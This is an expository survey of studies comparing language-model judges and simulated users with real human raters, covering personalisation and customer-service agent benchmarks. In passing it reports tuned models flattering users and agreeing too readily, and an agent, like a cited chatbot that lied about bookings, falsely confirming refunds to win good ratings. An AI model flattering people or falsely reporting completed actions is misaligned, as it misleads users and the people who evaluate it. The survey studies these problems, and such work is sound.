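AlpacaFarm's graders led to AlpacaEval, an automatic judge with slightly different annotators. Its scores show how much length can matter. AlpacaFarm asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and the simulated graders gave it a win rate of 61%. Without the limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval.

Two studies from 2026 checked language models' judgments of newly trained models against human judgments. In the label-propagation study, the automatic and human judgments favoured the same model in all six comparisons. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gave four language models and non-expert annotators the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a model before training and the other from after.

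| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Starting model better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 63.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| People | 50.7% | 8.7% | about 41% |

Language-model judges rated the trained model better far more often than people did, mostly because people declared more ties. Among the pairs with a winner, the trained model won 83% of the time with language-model judges and 85% with people. The two groups therefore agreed about which model was better, but a win rate from an automatic judge may overstate how many users would notice an improvement.

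Both checks concerned finished models, where a judge's errors can average out. During training, the model moves towards whatever the judge overrates. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests language-model judges against a gold model trained on votes for stories on Reddit. It observes that which pairs a judge and its reference disagree on matters as well as how often they disagree, because some pairs affect training more than others. The robot that learned to dive from a teacher who was right 96% of the time had the same problem. Researchers can try to correct a judge with a few human labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) imitates the biased judge by flipping 40% of labels at random, but random errors are easier to correct than a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

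### Imitating one particular rater

The 13 simulated raters in AlpacaFarm's pool together imitate a crowd, and none represents a particular person. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict individual raters' answers by showing a language model examples of each rater's earlier judgements.

Thirty-two professional annotators judged pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each task had 21 raters, who each made 100 judgements, choosing either answer or "neutral". Forty of each rater's judgements supplied examples for the models, and the other 60 were used for testing. Each model received one, two, four or eight examples. In some versions, it also received a log of the rater's clicks and mouse movements, or the rater's spoken explanation of each judgement. With four language models, this made 64 set-ups.

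| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Language model without examples | 0.452 | 0.496 |
| With the rater's examples, average of 64 set-ups | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| The rater's own most frequent answer | 0.499 | 0.468 |
| With the rater's examples, recommended set-up | 0.581 | 0.558 |

On average, the examples raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The predictions were not significantly better than always giving the rater's most frequent answer, which requires no language model. The recommended set-up, with eight examples and spoken explanations, did considerably better. It was also the best of 64 set-ups on harmlessness, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. After a correction for the number of set-ups, only three improved significantly on harmlessness and none did on helpfulness.

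Without examples, the language models erred mostly because they rarely answered "neutral". Raters gave that answer for 44% of harmlessness pairs and 31% of helpfulness pairs, while the models gave it at most 4% of the time. The models therefore got nearly all of the neutral pairs wrong, but they must have been right on roughly 80% of the harmlessness pairs where the rater had a preference. For one rater, their accuracy averaged 12%, almost certainly because this person chose "neutral" most of the time. Examples raised it to 53%. That rater and one other account for the entire average gain on harmlessness. With examples, accuracy rose for 10 of the 21 raters and fell for the other 11.

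The frequent neutral answers may also help explain why AI labels did so well on harmlessness in the study by Lee and colleagues, which used the same Anthropic dataset. The dataset's original labels always mark one answer as better, so if many pairs are equally safe, many of those labels are close to random. PaLM 2 could instead represent a tie by giving each answer a probability near one half.

A rater's examples carry some information specific to that rater. He and colleagues found that predictions made from a rater's own examples were better than predictions made from other raters' examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, and the advantage grew with the number of examples. On pairs where a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the pair, the simulation gave the rater's exact answer 37% of the time for harmlessness and 36% for helpfulness.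 They say that no knowledge of the group could provide this accuracy. That is true of a rule that always predicts the majority answer, since it would be wrong on all of these pairs, but a random guess among three answers would be right 33% of the time.

A gain this small means that the simulated raters differ mainly in how readily they abstain. If a researcher used 21 of them to test a personalised chatbot, the simulated raters would disagree much less about what makes a good answer than 21 real people would. A method that ignored individual tastes could then look almost as good as one that learned them. Raters who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict on both tasks, so the simulation was least accurate for the people with the most unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

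Better information about each rater improved the model's predictions but took longer to collect. The spoken explanations helped most, while the click logs usually made predictions worse. An explained judgement took a rater about six minutes, compared with just under a minute for an ordinary one. In the time needed for eight explained examples, the rater could have judged about 50 pairs directly instead of having the model predict those judgements.

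The four language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of the same examples. It is unclear how much more accurate their predictions could be, because He and colleagues didn't ask raters to judge the same pairs again later. If a rater would repeat only 70% of their answers, a model can't predict those answers much more accurately than that.

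## Personalised assistants judged by people and by simulated counterparts

A personalised assistant adapts its answers to one user, so a simulated user has to share the tastes of the person it replaces. A simulation that assigns tastes to the wrong people can still get every average right, but an assistant that learns to please those simulated users will annoy the real ones. The attempt by He and colleagues to imitate individual raters showed how hard this mismatch is to avoid.

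### An assistant trained on invented people

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained an assistant entirely on simulated users and then tried it on people. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimisation. It treats each user as a separate small learning problem, an approach known as meta-learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, in a loop:

1. The program picks a simulated user and draws a few of that user's earlier choices, usually four or eight.
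2. It puts these choices in the model's prompt, followed by a new question.
3. Training makes the answer that this user prefers more likely and the answer that the user rejects less likely.
4. The program moves on to another user.

After training, the model adapts to a new person using only the choices in its prompt. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of user, so the model also has to learn which tastes tend to go together. In an optional version, it first writes a description of the user, then answers with that description in its context.

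Singh and colleagues found no suitable public dataset of real choices, so they generated 1.378 million examples with language models. The examples cover three tasks: writing reviews in a user's preferred style, giving explanations suited to a user's level of education, and answering general questions such as requests for recommendations. The third task, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas who differ in age, gender and location.

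Singh and colleagues argue that the simulated users must be diverse, because a model trained on a narrow set would fail with people unlike them. Robotics engineers similarly train robots in many simulated worlds with randomly varied properties, in the hope that the real world falls somewhere among them. To get varied answers, Singh and colleagues had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one viewpoint might favour online videos and another a cooking class. With several models writing the answers, the average similarity between answers to the same question fell from 0.94 to 0.71.

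The simulated users must also be consistent. If a persona doesn't mention food, the labelling model may choose vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next, and no learner can infer a taste from those choices. When a persona didn't determine the choice in a pair, the program picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice again. This cut the uncertainty of a label from 92% to 19% of that of a coin toss. If all pairs were alike, the labelling model would have gone from giving its more common answer 66% of the time to 97%. The random choices also help to keep the personas from becoming stereotypes, although real people's tastes aren't random combinations either.

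### Why 87% and 70% are hard to compare

The abstract reports that FSPO won 87% of comparisons with simulated users and 70% with real ones, but the two averages cover different tasks and baselines. The 87% matches the mean of 80.4% for reviews, 97.8% for the easier version of the explanation task and 82.6% for Roleplay, all against the untuned starting model. People saw only Roleplay questions. They preferred FSPO to the starting model 68.2% of the time and to a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time, which averages 70%. The closest comparison is on Roleplay against the starting model, where FSPO won 82.6% of the time with simulated users and 68.2% with people.

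The judging still differed. For the simulated users, GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in both orders, with the full persona in its prompt, and the program discarded verdicts that changed with the order. That removes many close calls, which tends to push a win rate away from 50%. In the human study, 50 people each judged 11 questions, and all their close calls counted. The researchers also made the competing answers similar in length, format and number of viewpoints, so people had fewer superficial reasons to prefer one.

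The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean FSPO suited people less well. If people had the same tastes as the simulated users but randomly gave the opposite answer 22% of the time, a win rate of 82.6% would fall to 68.2%. AlpacaFarm's simulated labels included a similar share of random flips. Singh and colleagues had worked to remove such inconsistency from their simulated users, so some drop was likely.

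It is harder to tell whether people liked the answers because they were personalised. In the simulation, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, with no information about the individual user, beat the starting model 72.4% of the time. FSPO did about 10 points better. The human study didn't include the pooled model, and FSPO's 68.2% win rate with people was lower than the pooled model's with simulated users. FSPO's whole lead with people could therefore have come from answers that almost anyone would prefer.

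Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, similarly used the simulated daily routines of 1,000 personas to train an assistant that offers help without being asked. They then tested it with 34 people, who more often preferred the personalised assistant's responses. Training on invented people can evidently produce an assistant that real people like. But an invented persona has no real counterpart, so neither study could check whether a simulated user chose as a particular person would.

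### The same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues could make this check in their PRISM-X experiment. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and how they wanted AI to behave, then rated chatbots' answers for a dataset called PRISM. About two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.
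- Pooled tuning trained this model on the PRISM choices of all participants together, using direct preference optimisation.
- Individual tuning used the same choices but also learned ten special tokens for each participant, which the program put in front of the participant's prompts.
- Prompting gave a Llama model of 8 or 70 billion parameters the participant's demographic details and, for half the participants, a summary of their earlier preferences.

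Each participant completed four trials. One was about anything they liked, and the other three were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial, they wrote one opening prompt, saw all four models' answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked the conversations and rated them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favourite opening answer | Rating relative to the base model |
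|---|---|---|
| Individual tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both tuned models beat prompting, which did worse than no personalisation. Individual tuning was rated only 1.5 points higher than pooled tuning, and its lead in the rankings wasn't significant. This may be because individual tuning had only about 46 ratings per person to learn from.

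Length explains much of the tuned models' advantage. Their opening answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for prompting, and each extra 100 characters raised an answer's odds of winning by 57%. After a correction for length, pooled tuning had no significant lead over the base model in opening choices, but individual tuning kept a small one. Kirk and colleagues warn that prompting may work better with larger commercial models.

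Singh and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from individual information when they tested FSPO on the original PRISM choices. FSPO predicted which of two answers a participant had preferred 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled choices. But the test used existing answers, and a system can learn to recognise which of two answers a person will like without being able to write a better one. Only a study in which people judge new answers can measure whether it writes better ones.

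### A ceiling below 100%

GPT-4o then took the place of each participant, with that person's 2023 profile in its prompt. In total, 92% of the participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about AI behaviour still reflected their preferences, so outdated profiles probably explain little of what follows. Kirk and colleagues ran the simulation in three versions:

- In the transcript version, GPT-4o read the participant's own four conversations and ranked the models.
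- In the conversation version, it received only the instructions for the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them.
- The seeded version was the same, except that the conversations began with the participant's real opening prompt.

Even a perfect simulated participant would not match every ranking, because people don't fully agree with themselves. Kirk and colleagues measured this by turning each participant's four ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking the same person had given for the same conversations. The same model came first in both rankings in 68.8% of trials. Kendall's τ averaged 0.57, so on average about 4.7 of the six pairs of models were in the same order.

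This self-consistency baseline is a better ceiling than 100% because a ranking is an imperfect record of what someone likes. A participant who likes two models equally still has to put one first, and might put the other first a minute later. No simulation could predict that choice, and failing to do so wouldn't make the simulation a worse substitute for the person. A simulation that matches the baseline agrees with a participant's ranking as well as the participant's own second answer does.

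A simulation could still score above this baseline. Suppose each answer names the person's true favourite with the same probability, and mistakes fall evenly on the other three models. Two answers that agree 69% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, so a simulation that always named the true favourite would score about 82%. The baseline may also overstate people's consistency, because they rated and ranked the conversations in one sitting and could remember their first answers. They would probably have agreed with themselves less if they had repeated the ranking a week later.

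Agreement also depends on what the researchers measure. Participants' ratings and the amount they said they would pay for a model gave the same favourite 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first after the opening answers, agreed with their explicit judgements only about 30% to 39% of the time. A simulation that predicts what people say they prefer may therefore predict their behaviour poorly.

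### Good on the group, poor on the person

The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants, without trials in which a model had failed to answer properly.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 | 3.0 |
| Conversation version | 32.3% | 0.11 | 3.3 |
| Seeded version | about 32% | about 0.1 | 3.3 |
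| Transcript version | 40.1% | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| Participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 | 4.7 |

The conversation version is closest to how researchers would use simulated users without human data. On average, it put about a third of a pair more in the right order than a random ranking would. This small gain may not come from knowledge of the individual. The human results imply that participants ranked the individually tuned model first in about a third of trials, so always picking that model would identify about 33% of favourites, as many as GPT-4o did.

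GPT-4o's task was also harder in the conversation version, because it judged different conversations from the ones the participant had judged. A person might favour one model when asking about taxes and another when asking about grief. But giving GPT-4o the participant's opening prompt didn't help, so the difference in starting topic was probably not the main problem.

The transcript version beat the fixed rule by about 7 points. Some of that gain may also be unrelated to the person, because a transcript shows which model misunderstood a question or answered vaguely, and most readers would rate that model lower. Giving GPT-4o the same transcripts with another participant's profile would show how much the profile contributes, much as He and colleagues swapped examples between raters.

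Keeping only the participants whom GPT-4o imitated well wouldn't solve the problem either. Differences between participants explained only 5% to 8% of the variation in τ, so there was no large group for whom the simulation was reliably accurate.

The results for the whole group were much better. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's overall strength from all the rankings, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule to more than two options. The simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.99 in the transcript version, 0.98 in the conversation version and 0.95 in the seeded version. However, these correlations are based on only four models, two of which were well ahead of the others.

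Only the conversation version ranked all four models in the same order as people did. The transcript version ranked pooled tuning above individual tuning. People barely separated those two models, so the error is small, but it reverses the comparison that matters most for research on personalisation. The seeded version ranked prompting above the base model, although people clearly preferred the base model. A developer relying on it would have thought that adding user information to the prompt helped.

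### Errors that cancel and tastes that people share

Position bias helps explain why the simulation did so well on the group but so badly on individuals. The models appeared in random order, so each position should have won 25% of the time.

| Ranked first | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Transcript version | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Conversation version | 44.9% | 7.2% |

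In the conversation version, a model was over six times as likely to win from the first position as from the last, even though the prompt told GPT-4o not to let the order affect its ranking.

Random ordering gave each model the favoured position equally often, so the bias largely cancelled out in the group results. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order, but this still leaves each individual judgement biased. To reduce that bias, a researcher could repeat every ranking with the models in different orders and combine the results. This would cost several times as much, but still much less than a human study.

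The group ranking also held because GPT-4o shares many of people's general preferences. Both rewarded longer conversations to a similar degree and favoured answers that were specific, flattered the user or agreed too readily. The tuned models wrote more and scored higher on specificity and flattery. Ranking the models by the number of characters in their opening answers would have put the tuned models first, the base model third and prompting last. GPT-4o's recovery of that order is therefore weak evidence that it had represented 497 different people.

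The conversation version's preferences didn't fully match people's. People preferred models that behaved like a companion, for example by claiming shared experiences, but the conversation version didn't. The appendix also shows that flattery raised a model's odds of coming first slightly more in the conversation version than with people. These differences are small next to the position bias, but random ordering doesn't remove them from the averages.

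### Conversations that people would not have had

When GPT-4o chose what to talk about, it kept returning to familiar policy debates such as remote work, universal basic income and work–life balance. Topics that came up only with real participants included abortion, the war between Israel and the Palestinians, and UK immigration. Kirk and colleagues think safety training discourages GPT-4o from raising these topics. Participants also discussed events after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

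The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the participants did. Kirk and colleagues represented the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and measured the distances between users' messages. In each of the four topic areas, the distance was below a certain value for more than 90% of simulated pairs but fewer than 10% of human pairs. The contrast was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most.

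GPT-4o's messages differed in style too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded both sets of messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and undue agreement | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a friend | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Sharing personal views and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |

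The prompt had asked for casual messages of at most 50 words. A language model graded naturalness, and its repeated grades for the simulated messages agreed less well than its other grades did, so they need some caution. But a five-point gap is too large to be grading noise.

These differences changed how the assistants behaved. With simulated users instead of people, the models' replies scored 0.41 points higher for flattery, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for expressing opinions. With people, tuning changed the same scores by +0.50, +0.46 and −0.11. So replacing people with GPT-4o changed the flattery score about as much as tuning did, and the other two scores more. A developer who tested for these traits with simulated users could mistake an effect of the users for a property of the model.

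The two sides of a conversation also influenced each other differently. Kirk and colleagues took conversations of at least three user messages with the tuned models and predicted each side's score from its own previous score and the other side's latest score.

| Effect of a one-point rise | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flattery on the user's next message | +0.06 | +0.06 |
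| User's flattery on the model's reply | +0.15 | −0.08 |
| Model's friendliness on the user's next message | +0.07 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| User's friendliness on the model's reply | +0.14 | −0.08 |

Here "friendliness" means treating the other party as a companion. With people, both traits tended to reinforce themselves. A more flattering user got a more flattering reply, which made the user's next message slightly more flattering. With simulated users, the model became less flattering after a more flattering message, perhaps because the simulated users were already far more flattering than any ordinary person. The effects are small at each step, but because they run in opposite directions, a safety test that used these simulated users to look for escalating flattery could wrongly conclude that the model corrects itself.

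Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation as a common but fairly naive method. Newer simulators have more detailed personas or extra training on how people behave, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The gaps may therefore shrink, and the position bias should be the easiest to reduce. Better writing style alone wouldn't make a simulated user's preferences match a particular person's.

### Corrections to a coding assistant

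Preferences about how an assistant works may be easier to simulate than preferences about conversation, because they can be more concrete. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that repeat behaviour their users have already corrected, such as leaving temporary files behind. Their system turns a correction into a lasting rule, determines when the rule applies and, where possible, checks the agent's work against it.

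For their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues wrote three user profiles with preferences, conditions and exceptions. A simulated user corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks, and the agent then did new tasks without corrections. They report that they separately validated the simulation procedure against real users' correction histories. This tests the simulation directly, because a correction history records both when a person objected and what they asked for. They caution that simulated feedback can't capture how varied and unpredictable long-term work with people is.

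They also built a smaller test from the real corrections of one person, who had used coding agents daily for about two months. Six models attempted its 19 tasks, which have 29 checks. The conditions resemble some of those in the simulated-user experiments, so the rankings can be compared. The simulated results below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the ClawArena benchmark.

| What the agent had | Violations, real user's corrections | Violations, simulated users |
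|---|---|---|
| No record of past corrections | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| Mem0, a general memory system | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| All rules as text | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 46.0% | 49.8% |
| Relevant rules with checks | 29.9% | 34.7% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, though the percentages aren't comparable, since one column counts individual checks and the other counts rounds of work with at least one violation. Rules with checks come first in both, well ahead of Mem0, which beats having no record. The rankings differ only on whether selecting the relevant rules helps. With simulated users, selection improved results in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. With the real corrections, it made results worse by 1 point, a difference of fewer than two of the 174 judgements, so that test was too small to settle the question.

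One person's corrections can't show whether the ranking would hold for another user. They also came from past work, and the person didn't judge the new results. The comparison suggests that large differences between methods carry over to real preferences of this concrete kind, but it is no evidence that a simulated user can predict what a particular programmer will object to next.

### When the ranking depends on the individual

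Simulated users reproduce rankings of methods much better than individual judgements. When one method writes answers that most people prefer, as can happen when comparing tuning with prompting, errors about individuals mostly cancel out and the ranking is still reliable. But a personalised method can beat an equally good general one only by suiting each person better, so simulated users with the wrong individual tastes can't rank the two reliably.

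The direction of the error depends on how the researcher builds the simulated users. The FSPO personas have detailed tastes and apply them very consistently, so an assistant probably gains more by adapting to them than it would by adapting to people. GPT-4o's versions of the PRISM participants were too alike, so they may make adaptation look less useful than it is. The simulated raters of He and colleagues might do the same. Developers also test service agents on simulated customers, and a customer who is too agreeable can make an agent look more capable than it is.

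A simulated benefit from personalisation, whether large or small, is hard to interpret without human ratings. The useful human comparison is between models tuned on one person's choices and a model tuned on everyone's pooled choices, judged by the people who made those choices. Kirk and colleagues needed 530 participants to detect a difference of 1.5 points out of 100, and two versions of their simulation favoured different models.

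## Interactive tasks run with people and with simulated users

When a customer's goal can be written down, such as returning an air purifier, a simulated customer only has to lead the conversation to the outcome a real customer would have reached, even if their tastes differ. Researchers can check this by giving people and language models the same goal and comparing how often the task succeeds with each.

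### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024 to test language models as customer service agents that can look up and change a company's records. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Another language model plays the customer. It receives written instructions, for example to swap the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, put the price difference on a gift card and ask how much the refund is. The agent has the company's policies and access to its database, but it has to learn from the conversation what the customer wants.

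A program then compares the final database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to get. The task succeeds only if both checks pass.

The simulated customer doesn't grade anything here, but it still affects the score. If it forgets to mention the gift card, the agent fails. If it gives every detail in its first message, the agent has less to find out. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured this effect by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the customer on the 115 shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies with equally good agents could therefore report scores 9 points apart because they had chosen different simulated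 customers. (Newer models may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in training, which the study couldn't rule out.)

### People in the customer's seat

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's instructions to 451 people in the United States. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The participants chatted with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then answered a survey about whether the task had succeeded and how the conversation had felt. Thirty-one language models, four of them fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human, played the same customers with the same agent.

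The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. A developer who relied on the model with the highest success rate would miss about two in five of the failures that occurred with people. The agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realism.

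GPT-4o shows how a simulated customer can make the task easier:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode to return an air purifier, the participant typed only those. The agent couldn't find the account at first, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent found the wrong booking. The participant bluntly said so and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a different action.

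### How the User-Sim Index is built

Zhou and colleagues combine these comparisons in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six parts. Four of them cover the customer's behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, how the customer asks for or expresses doubt about things, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each contains several counts like those in the table. If a count is $M$ for the simulated customers and $H$ for people, its score is

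$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's polite messages, for example, score 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. A simulated customer that was too rude by the same ratio would get the same score.

The fifth part compares task outcomes. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and compute the calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\,\big|$$

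where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and the two $p$ values are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and human customers. The sixth part is the average difference between the simulated users' survey ratings and people's. Both errors are subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100, so that higher is better.

The first column of figures below compares one batch of participants with the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models.

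| Part | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Communication style accounts for more than 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, and task outcomes for only about 4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of the 31 models on the index, yet it matches people on task outcomes. A developer who wants to estimate an agent's success rate should look at the outcome part, because the overall index could lead to the wrong choice of simulator. Zerhoudi found something similar in tests of simulated search users, where general realism was almost unrelated to usefulness. Zhou and colleagues also advise reporting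 the parts of the index separately.

The reported agreement between people's ratings looks too high. Each conversation had only one participant to rate it, so the figure must compare people who had different conversations about the same task. An average difference of 2.6% would mean they chose the same point on a five-point scale about nine times in ten. The figure may come from comparing group averages, which would make people look more consistent than they are and exaggerate how far the simulators fall short of them.

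More capable models were not generally more realistic. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Only OpenAI's models tended to score higher as they became more capable. The fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

### Ratings, verdicts and an attempted repair

The language models also rated conversations more generously than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. It also reported much greater willingness to use the agent again than people did, but it judged task success slightly more strictly.

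Participants' judgements of success had little relation to the program's. They considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and in about 67% of those it marked as successes. Correct refusals explain part of the mismatch. If a customer asks for something that the policy forbids and the agent explains why it can't help, the database stays correct, so the program usually records a success, but the customer doesn't get what they wanted. The program can also record a failure when the agent solves the problem in an acceptable way that nobody had listed.

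People's verdicts can also be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so an agent that falsely confirms a refund may get a good rating, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did when it lied about bookings. The program would detect the false confirmation, though it misses other problems that people notice. A simulated customer's rating doesn't match either verdict very well.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

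| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Customer's words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages suggesting a different approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error, in points | – | 18 | 29 |
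| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information moved closer to the human figures, but the model became too uncertain and, despite the instruction to show frustration, less emotional. The outcomes also became less accurate. Zhou and colleagues call this a small first experiment that doesn't rule out a better prompt, but it shows that developers can't judge a fix only by the behaviour it was meant to change.

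### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether one simulated customer can represent people who speak different kinds of English. About 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of 18 shop tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer. The researchers removed names and personality hints from the instructions so that participants would write as themselves.

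They ran each task five times with the simulated customer and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This fixed the simulated success rate on the set at 50.0%. The table shows participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
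| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated customer matched speakers of Standard American English best, and speakers of African American English and Indian participants worst. The agent's success rate didn't differ significantly between countries, but within the United States it was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English of all ages and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American English.

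A company that tested only with the simulated customer would see a success rate close to that of the Standard American English group and no sign that the agent served the African American English group worse. Participants reported their own dialect, and the study kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English. It doesn't establish which features of people's messages caused the difference, but one clue is that the agent more often took the right action with a wrong detail for the African American English group (39% of tasks, against 25%).

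Across all US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 points. People succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that the simulated customer had never completed, but in only 39.0% of those it had completed in three of five runs. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the simulated customer's own results determined which tasks counted as hardest. When a task's simulated success rate is 0%, any error must be an underestimate. A task that the simulated customer would complete 30% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row and landing in the hardest group. Some of the underestimation would therefore appear even with a perfect simulator. The overestimate on moderate tasks doesn't have this problem,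 but it is based on only three tasks.

The same noise affects the attempts to improve the simulation. Telling GPT-4o to use fewer polite expressions reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and home city improved the fit to Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and city worsened the fit to Kenyans by 8.6. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty again after each change. Reducing politeness moved 11 of the 18 tasks to another difficulty level, which they take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But repeating the runs with the same prompt would move seven or eight tasks, if each task's true success rate were the one observed in its five runs.

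### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that agents usually do better with simulated customers than with people. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the average gap for US participants was about 5 points (50.0% against 45.2%), much smaller than the other study's 14-point gap between people and the simulator that produced the highest success rate. For speakers of Standard American English aged 35 and over, the simulated rate was about 2 points lower than the rate with real people. The error depends on which model simulates the customer and on who the real customers are, so developers can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount.

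It is unclear from these studies whether the direction of the difference reverses on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues report that it does, but their result has the weakness just described. Zhou and colleagues' index uses the size of the difference at each level of difficulty but not its direction, so it can't confirm the result.

Both studies found that GPT-4o used polite expressions two to three times as often as people did. Their findings on message length agree less. Zhou and colleagues found that people often send very short messages and GPT-4o almost never does, while in the other study GPT-4o averaged 13.4 words per message and US participants about 12.5.

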